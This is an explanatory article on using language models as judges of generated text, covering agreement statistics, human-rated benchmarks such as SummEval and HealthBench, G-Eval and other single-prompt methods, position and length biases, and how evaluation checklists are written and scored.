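# LLM-as-a-judge evaluation: checklists compared with single prompts and multi-agent judges

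## What an LLM judge is and how its judgements are checked

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares pieces of text, most often text written by another language model. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, test summarisers and check medical answers against physicians' criteria. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, and *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that they agree poorly with human judgement. Human grading remains the standard, but it is slow and expensive, so LLM judges serve as a cheaper substitute. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies treat the LLM judge as a virtual annotator and compare its verdicts with those of people on the same items.

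*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) includes a machine-written summary of a news story about a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. A tourist filmed the fall. The summary opens with the tourist, continues as if the tourist had fallen, and ends with the incident "caught on a manhole cover". The task is to grade this summary for relevance, meaning how well it selects the article's important content. Relevance is a dimension, a broad quality that a grader rates separately from others such as fluency. Three experts gave the summary an average of 3.7 for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating on a short ordered scale like this is called a Likert score.

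A single-prompt judge receives the article, the summary, a definition of relevance and the scale in one prompt, and returns one number, such as a 4. G-Eval, a widely used method from 2023, works this way. The scoring is holistic because the judge weighs everything at once.

A checklist judge would instead answer several narrow questions, such as whether the summary reports the guard's fall, whether it states each fact only once, and whether it leaves out details that a reader could do without. Each question tests one criterion, a single requirement within the dimension, and a simple rule turns the answers into a score. Scoring by separate criteria is called analytic scoring. In CheckEval, the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

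A multi-agent judge would give the summary to several model instances. They may vote independently, without seeing each other's answers, or they may debate. In a debate, one instance might object that the tourist's name is padding, another might reply that the film is the reason the story made the news, and each would then give its verdict. ChatEval, the debate system of Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), does not require the instances to agree and takes their majority vote or mean score. The designs can also be combined, for instance by giving the same checklist to a panel of judges.

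Each design can work pointwise, scoring one text at a time, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. A pairwise judge does not have to decide exactly what a score of 4 means, but the number of judgements grows quickly. For 16 summaries of one article, pointwise judging takes 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Pairwise judging can also introduce position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders.

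### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, or raw agreement, which is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It suits pass/fail verdicts and pairwise choices. It is crude for Likert scales because, when the human gave a 5, a judge's score of 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1.

For graded scores, most studies report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose experts rank four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair. The judge orders five of the six pairs as the experts do and reverses one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each item's two ranks. For n items without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here gives 0.80. Because the two measures can give different values for the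 same rankings, a τ from one study cannot be compared directly with a ρ from another. Likert scores produce many ties, and a variant called τ-b corrects for them.

Rank correlation does not measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that marks every summary one point below the experts has a perfect rank correlation with them, even though it never gives the same score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average size of the judge's error and a separate check at the pass mark.

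The correlation also depends on whether it ranks individual responses or whole systems. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) tested an automatic measure of dialogue quality on the Topical-Chat data. The measure's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.42 over individual responses but 1.0 over the systems that produced them. Averaging over many responses cancels errors, so a measure can rank systems correctly and still be a weak guide to any one response.

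Neither accuracy nor rank correlation takes account of agreement by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) does so for two raters:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share to expect if each rater kept the same overall rate of passes and fails but handed them out at random. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Take two judges that each mark 100 summaries pass or fail and give the same verdict on 80 of them:

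| Passes per judge | Both pass | Only one passes | Both fail | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90 of 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

If two judges agree on 80% of summaries and each passes half, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If each passes 90% instead, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18 = −0.11. In the second case, the judges never fail the same summary, so their 80% agreement is no evidence that they can identify bad summaries.

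The correction can mislead when one answer is rare, because a few disagreements can pull κ down even though the raters nearly always agree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), human annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Their κ on it was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures for this reason. To interpret κ, a reader needs at least the base rate, and preferably the full table of counts.

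The difference is large in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with 2,391 expert pairwise judgements. The judge with the highest κ, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its κ was 0.511. Ties probably explain some of the gap, because the 84.9% figure leaves out comparisons that people called a draw.

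Fleiss' κ extends the idea to three or more raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, averages it over the items, and corrects for the overall frequency of each verdict. Krippendorff's α (alpha) uses disagreement instead. Its formula is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) explains that α works with any number of raters, handles missing ratings and fits ordered scales, where it can treat 4 against 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

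Unlike a rank correlation, α also falls when a judge is consistently too harsh. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, grade SummEval summaries. Measured against the median expert rating, α was 0.48 and 0.52 for relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that their instructions caused the poor fluency results, because the instructions asked for text without formatting problems and every SummEval summary is in lower case.

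Reporting several agreement coefficients does not always add evidence. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b and Pearson correlation are equal on yes-or-no verdicts. Fleiss' κ and Krippendorff's α are nearly equal on such verdicts, differing by about 0.001 with three judges, 100 items and a κ of 0.6. This matters for checklists because their individual answers are yes or no.

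The measured agreement on a checklist also depends on how its criteria are combined. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, an easy criterion applies to 80% of items and has a κ of 0.9, while a hard one applies to 5% and has a κ of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a κ near 0.85, but averaging the two κ values gives 0.55.

### The human-rated test sets

Most of the evidence on LLM judges comes from a few collections of text that people have already graded.

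SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, generated by 16 systems dating from 2017 to 2019. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written on summarisation rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts gave most of the systems average scores above 4.5 for fluency and consistency.

The Topical-Chat ratings come from Mehri and Eskenazi and cover 360 responses, six for each of 60 conversations. Three raters from a group of six dialogue researchers scored each response on six qualities, using scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 3 or 1 to 5. Two of the six responses were written by people and averaged 4.25 and 4.80 for overall quality, while the machine-written ones averaged 2.3 to 2.8. A judge can therefore achieve much of its correlation with these ratings by distinguishing human responses from those of an old model.

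The FairEval set has 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) had three of its researchers independently mark each pair as a win, tie or loss, and used the majority label. Each question accounts for 1.25 percentage points of a judge's accuracy, so small differences on this set are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

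LLMBar consists of pairs of responses in which one is labelled as better, and some pairs are included specifically to mislead an LLM judge. Its annotators agreed more than 90% of the time. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) uses 885 pairs from LLMBar, including reworked versions of FairEval and two other sets.

InFoBench tests how well models follow instructions. Its human-scored part has 250 responses, from five models on 50 tasks. Three language-processing specialists rated each response from 1 to 5. Furuhashi and colleagues cite correlations between the raters' scores of only 0.353 on the easy tasks and 0.519 on the hard ones.

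In the HealthBench meta-evaluation, physicians judged whether a medical answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

### Agreement with people, between judges and over repeated runs

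The same coefficients can describe different comparisons. Human agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match those of human raters. Inter-judge agreement is how closely the verdicts of different judge models match one another. Test-retest reliability is how closely a judge's verdicts match its own earlier ones when it grades the same items again.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on SummEval. With the original instructions, α between the judges was 0.577. Kendall's τ between their average score and the average expert rating was 0.501. On repeated runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its score in 2% of comparisons and GPT-6 Luna in 25%. Haiku ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

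A judge can have high test-retest reliability and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. Both models judged every pair in both orders, yet the share of wins that went to one position differed from an even split by 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini.

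Agreement within a group of raters also does not guarantee that their scores match those of experts. In SummEval, the five crowd workers had an α of 0.49 among themselves, slightly above the experts' 0.41 in their first round, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers let their overall impression of a summary affect their scores on every dimension. Judge models could likewise have high inter-judge agreement because they share a scoring habit that no expert has.

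### The limit set by human disagreement

A judge cannot agree with every human rater when the raters disagree with each other. The experts' α on SummEval was 0.41 and rose to 0.71 only after a second round, in which they reviewed their most divergent ratings and could see each other's scores. The higher figure is the reliability of the published ratings, but it overstates how much three experts would agree when rating independently. Relevance and coherence remained the most disputed dimensions, so a correlation of 0.5 with expert relevance ratings is a better result than the same correlation on a dimension where the experts were nearly unanimous.

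On HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every case had exactly two graders, any verdict on those cases would contradict one of them, so a judge's average agreement with individual physicians could not exceed about 89%. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement, since Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was grading. They attribute 15.8% to which criterion applied and nearly all the rest to the particular case. Physicians disagree most often about answers of middling quality.

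The agreement between two people is not a strict upper limit on how well a judge can agree with them. In the same two-grader setting, the physicians would match each other 77.5% of the time, while a judge could reach 89%. A panel's average is also more reliable than a single member's grades. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, α for a single annotator's grades was 0.571, while the reliability of the panel mean was 0.802. A judge therefore needs no special insight to match a panel better than a typical panellist does.

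A judge's score should be compared with a human score measured in the same way. On the FairEval set, Chan and colleagues report that the three human raters matched the majority on 68.8%, 76.3% and 70% of questions. Each rater's own vote presumably counted towards that majority, which would have raised these figures, but a judge at 65% is still much closer to human performance than it would seem without them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average κ is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801 on that data.

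All of this assumes that each item has one right rating. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that instructions often allow more than one reasonable reading, while the usual procedure makes each rater pick a single score and then merges the scores into one label. For example, the instructions may not settle whether a summary of the guard's fall should include the tourist's name. One careful reader could give the summary a 3 for relevance and another a 4, and a judge that agreed with one would be marked wrong against the other's label.

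## Judging with a single prompt

A single-prompt judge is the baseline for both checklists and multi-agent judges. How well it performs depends on what its prompt contains.

### The parts of the prompt

The simplest version is a zero-shot prompt, which contains no graded examples. It gives the judge only the article, the summary, and a request for a relevance score from 1 to 5, so the judge has to infer what relevance covers and what separates a 3 from a 4.

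A rubric defines the dimension in writing and may also describe each score level. For example, the prompt in *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means the answer matches a reference answer apart from minor omissions.

Many developers also ask the judge to explain its score, and the explanation needs to come first. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation that follows the score cannot influence it. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, moving the explanation before the score raised accuracy on the FairEval questions from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. Those results are from 2023, and the instruction may now add less because many current models reason before they answer.

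Graded examples show the judge how strict to be. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added a good, a middling and a poor response, each with its score, to a holistic InFoBench prompt. Kendall's τ with the human ratings rose from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama 3.1 70B, though neither gain was statistically significant. More examples are not always better. On student essays, cutting the original rubrics' 10 to 18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's τ from 0.437 to 0.387 for one task but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 for another. The first task's rubric included explanations of each example's score and the second's did not, which may account for the difference.

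A judge can check a response against a reference answer. If there isn't one, the judge can write its own, as the prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) requires it to do before comparing two responses. This presumably helps only on questions the judge can answer correctly.

The last choice is between pointwise and pairwise format. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared pointwise scores with verdicts from pairwise prompts that force a choice, and found that the verdicts can overstate the evidence for a difference in quality.

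### G-Eval

The best-known single-prompt method comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*. It has four steps:

1. The developer writes a short introduction to the task and a definition of one dimension, such as coherence.
2. The model reads this text and writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, it wrote that the grader should identify the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and then assign a score.
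3. The developer combines the introduction, definition and steps with the article and the summary. The prompt ends in a form with a blank next to the word "Coherence", and the model fills in a number.
4. The final score is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.

The fourth step addresses the common problem of tied scores. Liu and colleagues noticed that one number, such as 3, often dominated the scores, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries received the same score. A developer can detect this by counting how often the judge uses each score and comparing the counts with those of human raters.

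For possible scores s₁ to sₙ with probabilities p(s₁) to p(sₙ), the weighted score is:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose, for the summary about the guard's fall, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a relevance score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. The weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. For another summary, the probabilities might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for a weighted score of 3.7. A judge that printed only its most likely score would give both summaries a 4.

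Models sometimes assign some probability to output that is not a valid score. Huynh and colleagues correct for this by dividing each valid score's probability by the total for all valid scores. GPT-4's probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu and colleagues ran the prompt 20 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score instead. Four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would again give a score of 4.1. Researchers still use the weighting. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, applies it to GPT-4o's ratings of model responses on a scale from 0 to 100.

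Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. The table gives GPT-4's Spearman correlation with the SummEval experts.

| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 |
| With task introduction and definition | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 |
| With generated steps as well | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |

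Most of the improvement came from telling the model what to grade. The introduction and definition added between 0.036 and 0.072, while the generated steps added at most 0.023.

The benefit of the weighting is less clear. It raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation for relevance from 0.511 to 0.547 but lowered Kendall's τ from 0.444 to 0.433. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower τ to the way it handles ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement. Weighting breaks the ties and puts some of the tied items in the wrong order.

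### SEEval and the choice of baseline

*SEEval* (Wu, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a step called self-explanation to G-Eval. Before grading, the model processes the G-Eval prompt for a dimension and generates an explanation of what the task means, what is new in it and how it relates to the model's existing knowledge. The developer then includes this explanation in the prompt for every text graded on that dimension. An earlier method, Analyze-Rate, instead has the judge write a new analysis of each text before scoring it. Wu and colleagues suggest that self-explanation helps by restating the task in familiar terms and dividing a vague criterion into smaller steps.

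With one run per summary, Claude 3 Sonnet reached an average Spearman correlation on SummEval of 0.524 using SEEval, 0.496 using Analyze-Rate and 0.487 using G-Eval. Sampling 20 times took more than 20 times as long and raised Analyze-Rate to 0.530, but barely changed SEEval (0.528) or G-Eval (0.484). G-Eval's correlation changed more on individual criteria, rising from 0.454 to 0.526 for coherence and falling from 0.571 to 0.470 for consistency.

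Self-explanation helped less with a better model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, G-Eval alone scored 0.536 on SummEval, higher than SEEval had scored with the older model. SEEval's lead over G-Eval fell from 0.037 to 0.026 on SummEval and from 0.075 to 0.008 on Topical-Chat. Newer models have since replaced both judges, and the lead may be even smaller with a current one.

A reported gain over "a single prompt" may be a gain over a weak prompt. If a researcher compares a detailed checklist with a prompt that simply asks for a judgment, only the checklist judge is told what good work looks like. A fairer comparison would use a holistic rubric that contains the same requirements as the checklist, describes the score levels, includes a few graded examples and asks for reasons before one overall score. CheckEval compares its checklist method with G-Eval and SEEval, which are stronger baselines than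 a simple request for a judgment, but G-Eval's published prompt for summary coherence has no graded examples and does not describe the individual score levels.

### Position bias

A developer can measure position bias by counting how often the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. In 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* found that ChatGPT, acting as the judge, preferred Vicuna-13B's answers to its own on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. This happened even though the prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict.

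Current judges do better on some tasks, but the problem remains. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency, and the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a paper on advertising in chatbot responses, reports that eight judges had an average error of 31.4% after a swap, with none below 24%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to choose a winner, they reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts.

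How often a judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers is swapped is a different measure from how much it favours one position overall. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and changes its verdict on 30. If it chose the answer shown first both times in 15 of those pairs and the answer shown second both times in the other 15, neither position gains overall. If it chose the answer shown first both times in all 30, the first position wins 130 of the 200 judgements, or 65%. A developer needs both figures, because a judge that favours neither position overall can still be unreliable on individual pairs.

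The position a judge favours also changes with the task and the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, Zarei and colleagues found that the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for only one. On MT-Bench, however, Norman and colleagues found that the same model's split between positions differed from an even one by only 0.041. A bias figure from a published benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a test with one's own prompt and texts.

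Developers combine the verdicts from the two orders in different ways. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* averages each answer's scores from both positions. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only when both orders give the same winner, and otherwise a tie. If the judge gives a signed score for how much better the first answer is, the formulas in *AgentLens* (2026) separate the real difference from the effect of order:

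difference = (s(A,B) − s(B,A))/2

order effect = (s(A,B) + s(B,A))/2

Here s(A,B) is the score with A first. If that score is 3 and the score with B first is −1, then A is better by 2 points and being first adds 1 point.

A developer can also let the judge call a pair equal. Zarei and colleagues combined this option with a reflection step, in prompts that covered each criterion separately, and reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Their measure counts "equal" in both orders as consistent, so part of the improvement may come from the judge declining to choose. The disagreement rate is therefore best reported with the number of pairs that still have a winner. But Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that position bias became worse when they added a tie option to a prompt that asked GPT-4-Turbo for its reasoning.

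Position bias is less harmful when the aim is to rank many texts. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models on school texts that teachers had compared for readability. After the two texts in a pair swapped positions, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 66% of the pairs closest in the teachers' ranking and on 96% of those furthest apart. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs overall, but its final ranking still had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers', close to the 0.691 of GPT-5.4-nano, which gave the same verdict on 78%.

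The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each text i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ−θⱼ)). When two strengths are almost equal, this probability is near 0.5, so a changed verdict has little effect on the ranking. This is little help to a developer choosing between two similar systems, because most of the pairs will be close.

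### Preference for length

A developer can test for length bias by checking how often the longer answer wins, then repeating the test with answers of similar length. In the original drafts Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then had the models revise every summary to about a tenth of the article's length, and the share fell to 57%.

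The 74% figure does not measure bias alone, since a longer summary may contain more useful information and the study had no human ratings to compare with. But it shows that length can influence a comparison of two systems even when the gap is small.

Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on verdicts on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled news summaries. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. The studies also used different texts and prompts, and Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single prompt.

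### Inconsistent rankings

Pairwise verdicts can also fail to form a ranking, because a judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A developer can find such cycles by checking every group of three answers that the judge has compared with one another.

Xu and colleagues checked whether a judge's verdicts on three chatbots were consistent with one another, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their win rate against one fixed model. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%. These rates include cases in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. When the researchers allowed no ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rate was below 3% in every group.

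Full cycles also appear to be rare with newer judges. Brocai and Becker found practically none. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7% of the groups in which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped. In the worst cases, though, fewer than 170 of 800 groups met that condition, because position bias left the others with too few stable verdicts to form a ranking.

Smaller inconsistencies still affect leaderboards. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of chatbots and fitting a Bradley–Terry model removes the dependence on one opponent. After an adjustment for length, this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking from human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964. Asking for reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts more stable when the two answers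 swapped places, but it raised the number of inconsistent groups among closely matched chatbots from 68 to 153.

### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different scores. A developer can test this by rewording the prompt several times and grading the same texts with each version. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures the effect with an index that is lower when wording matters less, and treats 0.10 or below as consistent. For judges of text on SummEval, Topical-Chat and a third dataset, the index was generally below 0.30, but only some combinations of model and criterion were below 0.10. Larger models were less sensitive to wording when judging text, but not when judging images, where the index ranged from 0.16 to 1.32.

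### What repeated sampling can repair

Running the same prompt several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation but not consistent error. Suppose a judge scores each summary one point too low on average, and its scores for the same summary vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging nine independent runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.6/√9 = 0.2, but the result is still one point too low on average.

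*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found this pattern in practice. Between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeated runs came from the sampling temperature of 0.7. Changing the temperature to 0 shifted how strict the judges were by at most 9 points in 1,000. According to the audit, repeating the runs makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Repeated runs help show whether a small difference between systems is meaningful. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded samples of 200 items ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

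Extra runs may help more if they also vary something that causes bias, such as the order of the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* compared six written evaluations of each pair in one order with three in each order. Using both orders raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%, gains of between one and three correct verdicts.

Disagreement between runs can also show which results a person should check. The same study calculated the entropy of the six verdicts on each question, which is zero when all six agree and rises as they split. People then judged the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Some of that gain was probably automatic, because the same human majority appears to have decided both those verdicts and the answer key.

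## Writing a checklist and turning its answers into a score

A checklist lets the developer decide how much each strength or flaw matters by choosing the questions and the rule that combines the answers, while a single prompt leaves that to the judge model. CheckEval is a good first example because Lee and colleagues published the number of questions at each stage and tested several parts of the method separately.

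### CheckEval's procedure

People first choose the dimensions and divide each into sub-dimensions. Lee and colleagues divided the coherence of SummEval summaries into topic maintenance, logical flow and a consistent point of view. They then wrote a seed question for each. For logical flow, the question is whether the summary presents information in a logical order. Every question needs a yes-or-no answer, and "yes" must always mean better text.

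Lee and colleagues had people do these steps because models working alone often departed from the benchmark's definitions, for example by confusing coherence with fluency. They also found that very narrow seeds led the model to write follow-up questions that strayed from the original intent.

A good question tests only one thing. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn against criteria such as "accurate and well-written", which has no right answer for a text that is accurate but clumsy. They also recommend asking about something observable. It is easier for a judge to check whether a response cites three peer-reviewed sources than whether it shows excellent research.

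GPT-4o then expands the seeds in two ways. Diversification adds questions about other aspects of the same quality, and elaboration adds more detailed versions of the seed. For example, from a seed about correct spelling, diversification produced a question about incomplete sentences, and elaboration produced one about the spelling of proper nouns. Both start from the seeds, so GPT-4o never elaborates a question that diversification added.

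Finally, GPT-4o filters the combined list by removing questions that belong to another dimension, repeat another question, or would not indicate better text when the answer is "yes". The table shows the counts for SummEval.

| Dimension | Seeds | Diversified | Elaborated | Removed | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 23 |
| Consistency | 3 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 29 |
| Fluency | 4 | 11 | 24 | 4 | 35 |
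| Relevance | 5 | 5 | 21 | 5 | 26 |

The coherence checklist had 23 questions (3 seeds, 7 diversified and 13 elaborated), and the filter removed none of them. It removed 9 of 122 questions across all four dimensions and 1 of 106 on Topical-Chat.

Lee and colleagues also ran the method without each of these steps. Without the filter, the average correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.48 on SummEval and fell from 0.55 to 0.54 on Topical-Chat. Without the added questions, it fell to 0.46 on SummEval and 0.53 on Topical-Chat. That version appears to have used only the seed questions, which would mean that 15 questions did almost as well as 113 on SummEval. A developer could reasonably start with a short list and add questions only where it misses flaws that people notice.

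### Filtering by results

CheckEval's filter may have had little effect because there was little to remove: people had written the seed questions, and the model's additions stayed close to them. In *Prosa*, by contrast, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a model write all the criteria for 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, and their filters removed 34.9% of the 12,920 criteria it produced.

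Three judges graded responses from 16 models. The researchers removed a criterion if at least two judges passed every model on it, failed every model on it, or failed the two best models while passing the worst one. They also removed criteria on which one judge changed its verdict across three identical runs. These filters use the judges' answers, whereas CheckEval's uses only the wording of the questions.

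After filtering, the average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking rose by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100. Much of this increase could come from removing criteria that every model passes. These add the same amount to every score, so removing them spreads the scores out without adding any information. If all the removed criteria had been of this kind, the gap would have risen to 2.22 × 12,920/8,408 = 3.41 points. The wider gap is therefore weak evidence that filtering improved the criteria.

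### Where the criteria come from

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that can reproduce several published checklist methods. The paper sorts them into five types by how a model produces the questions.

| Type | What the model starts from | One list for each | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The request, sometimes with a reference answer | Request | TICK, RocketEval |
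| Contrastive | Good and bad responses to the request | Request | RLCF, candidate-based version |
| Deductive | Dimensions that experts have defined | Task | CheckEval |
| Inductive | Feedback or observations from reviewers | Task | A method based on user feedback |
| Interactive | Remarks that people and models make while grading | Task | InteractEval |

TICK gives a model the user's request and prompts it to write a checklist specific to that request. RocketEval also gives the model a reference answer. Contrastive methods collect responses of different quality, usually from weaker models, and then prompt a model to identify what separates the good ones from the bad.

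A checklist written for one request can include questions about specific details, such as whether a summary of the Queen's Guard story reports the guard's fall. A fixed checklist for all summaries can only refer to "the main event", so the judge must work out what that was. But a fixed checklist applies the same questions to every text. When each request has its own checklist, a score of 0.8 may be harder to earn on one request than on another, so comparisons are fair only between systems that answered the same requests.

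Reference answers help the model write specific questions, but they can also bias the list towards a particular kind of answer. In Prosa, GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three responses, including one of its own and one from Gemini 3 Pro. Those two models later came first and third in the ranking. They may be the best models, but the criteria could also favour points made in their responses. Using several judges would not reveal this problem, because every judge received the same criteria.

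Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025), in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, write the checklist from both the instruction and the response under evaluation. Their system, CE-Judge, first outlines both texts. It then writes one list from the full response and the instruction's outline, and another from the full instruction and the response's outline. The combined list covers points from both texts. Because the checklist depends on the response, two responses to the same instruction get different questions.

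People can also write the entire checklist. InFoBench splits each instruction into yes-or-no requirements, and HealthBench uses physicians' criteria for medical answers. ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants, has 65 questions, each with 6 to 21 criteria. AI researchers wrote these criteria from key insights in reference material and then reviewed them. Expert checklists can include knowledge that a model lacks, but they take time to write and cannot cover requests that nobody anticipated.

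Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD) refines a list of criteria in repeated rounds. As Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe it, RRD splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes those that overlap or conflict, and flags those whose verdicts point in the wrong direction when checked against a weak model. For example, if the main event in a story is a fall, a question about whether a summary covers it could become separate questions about who fell, where and why. CheckEval also makes questions more detailed, but only once. Prosa uses RRD's prompts for writing and answering criteria but not its repeated splitting, so Prosa's results do not show whether the splitting helps.

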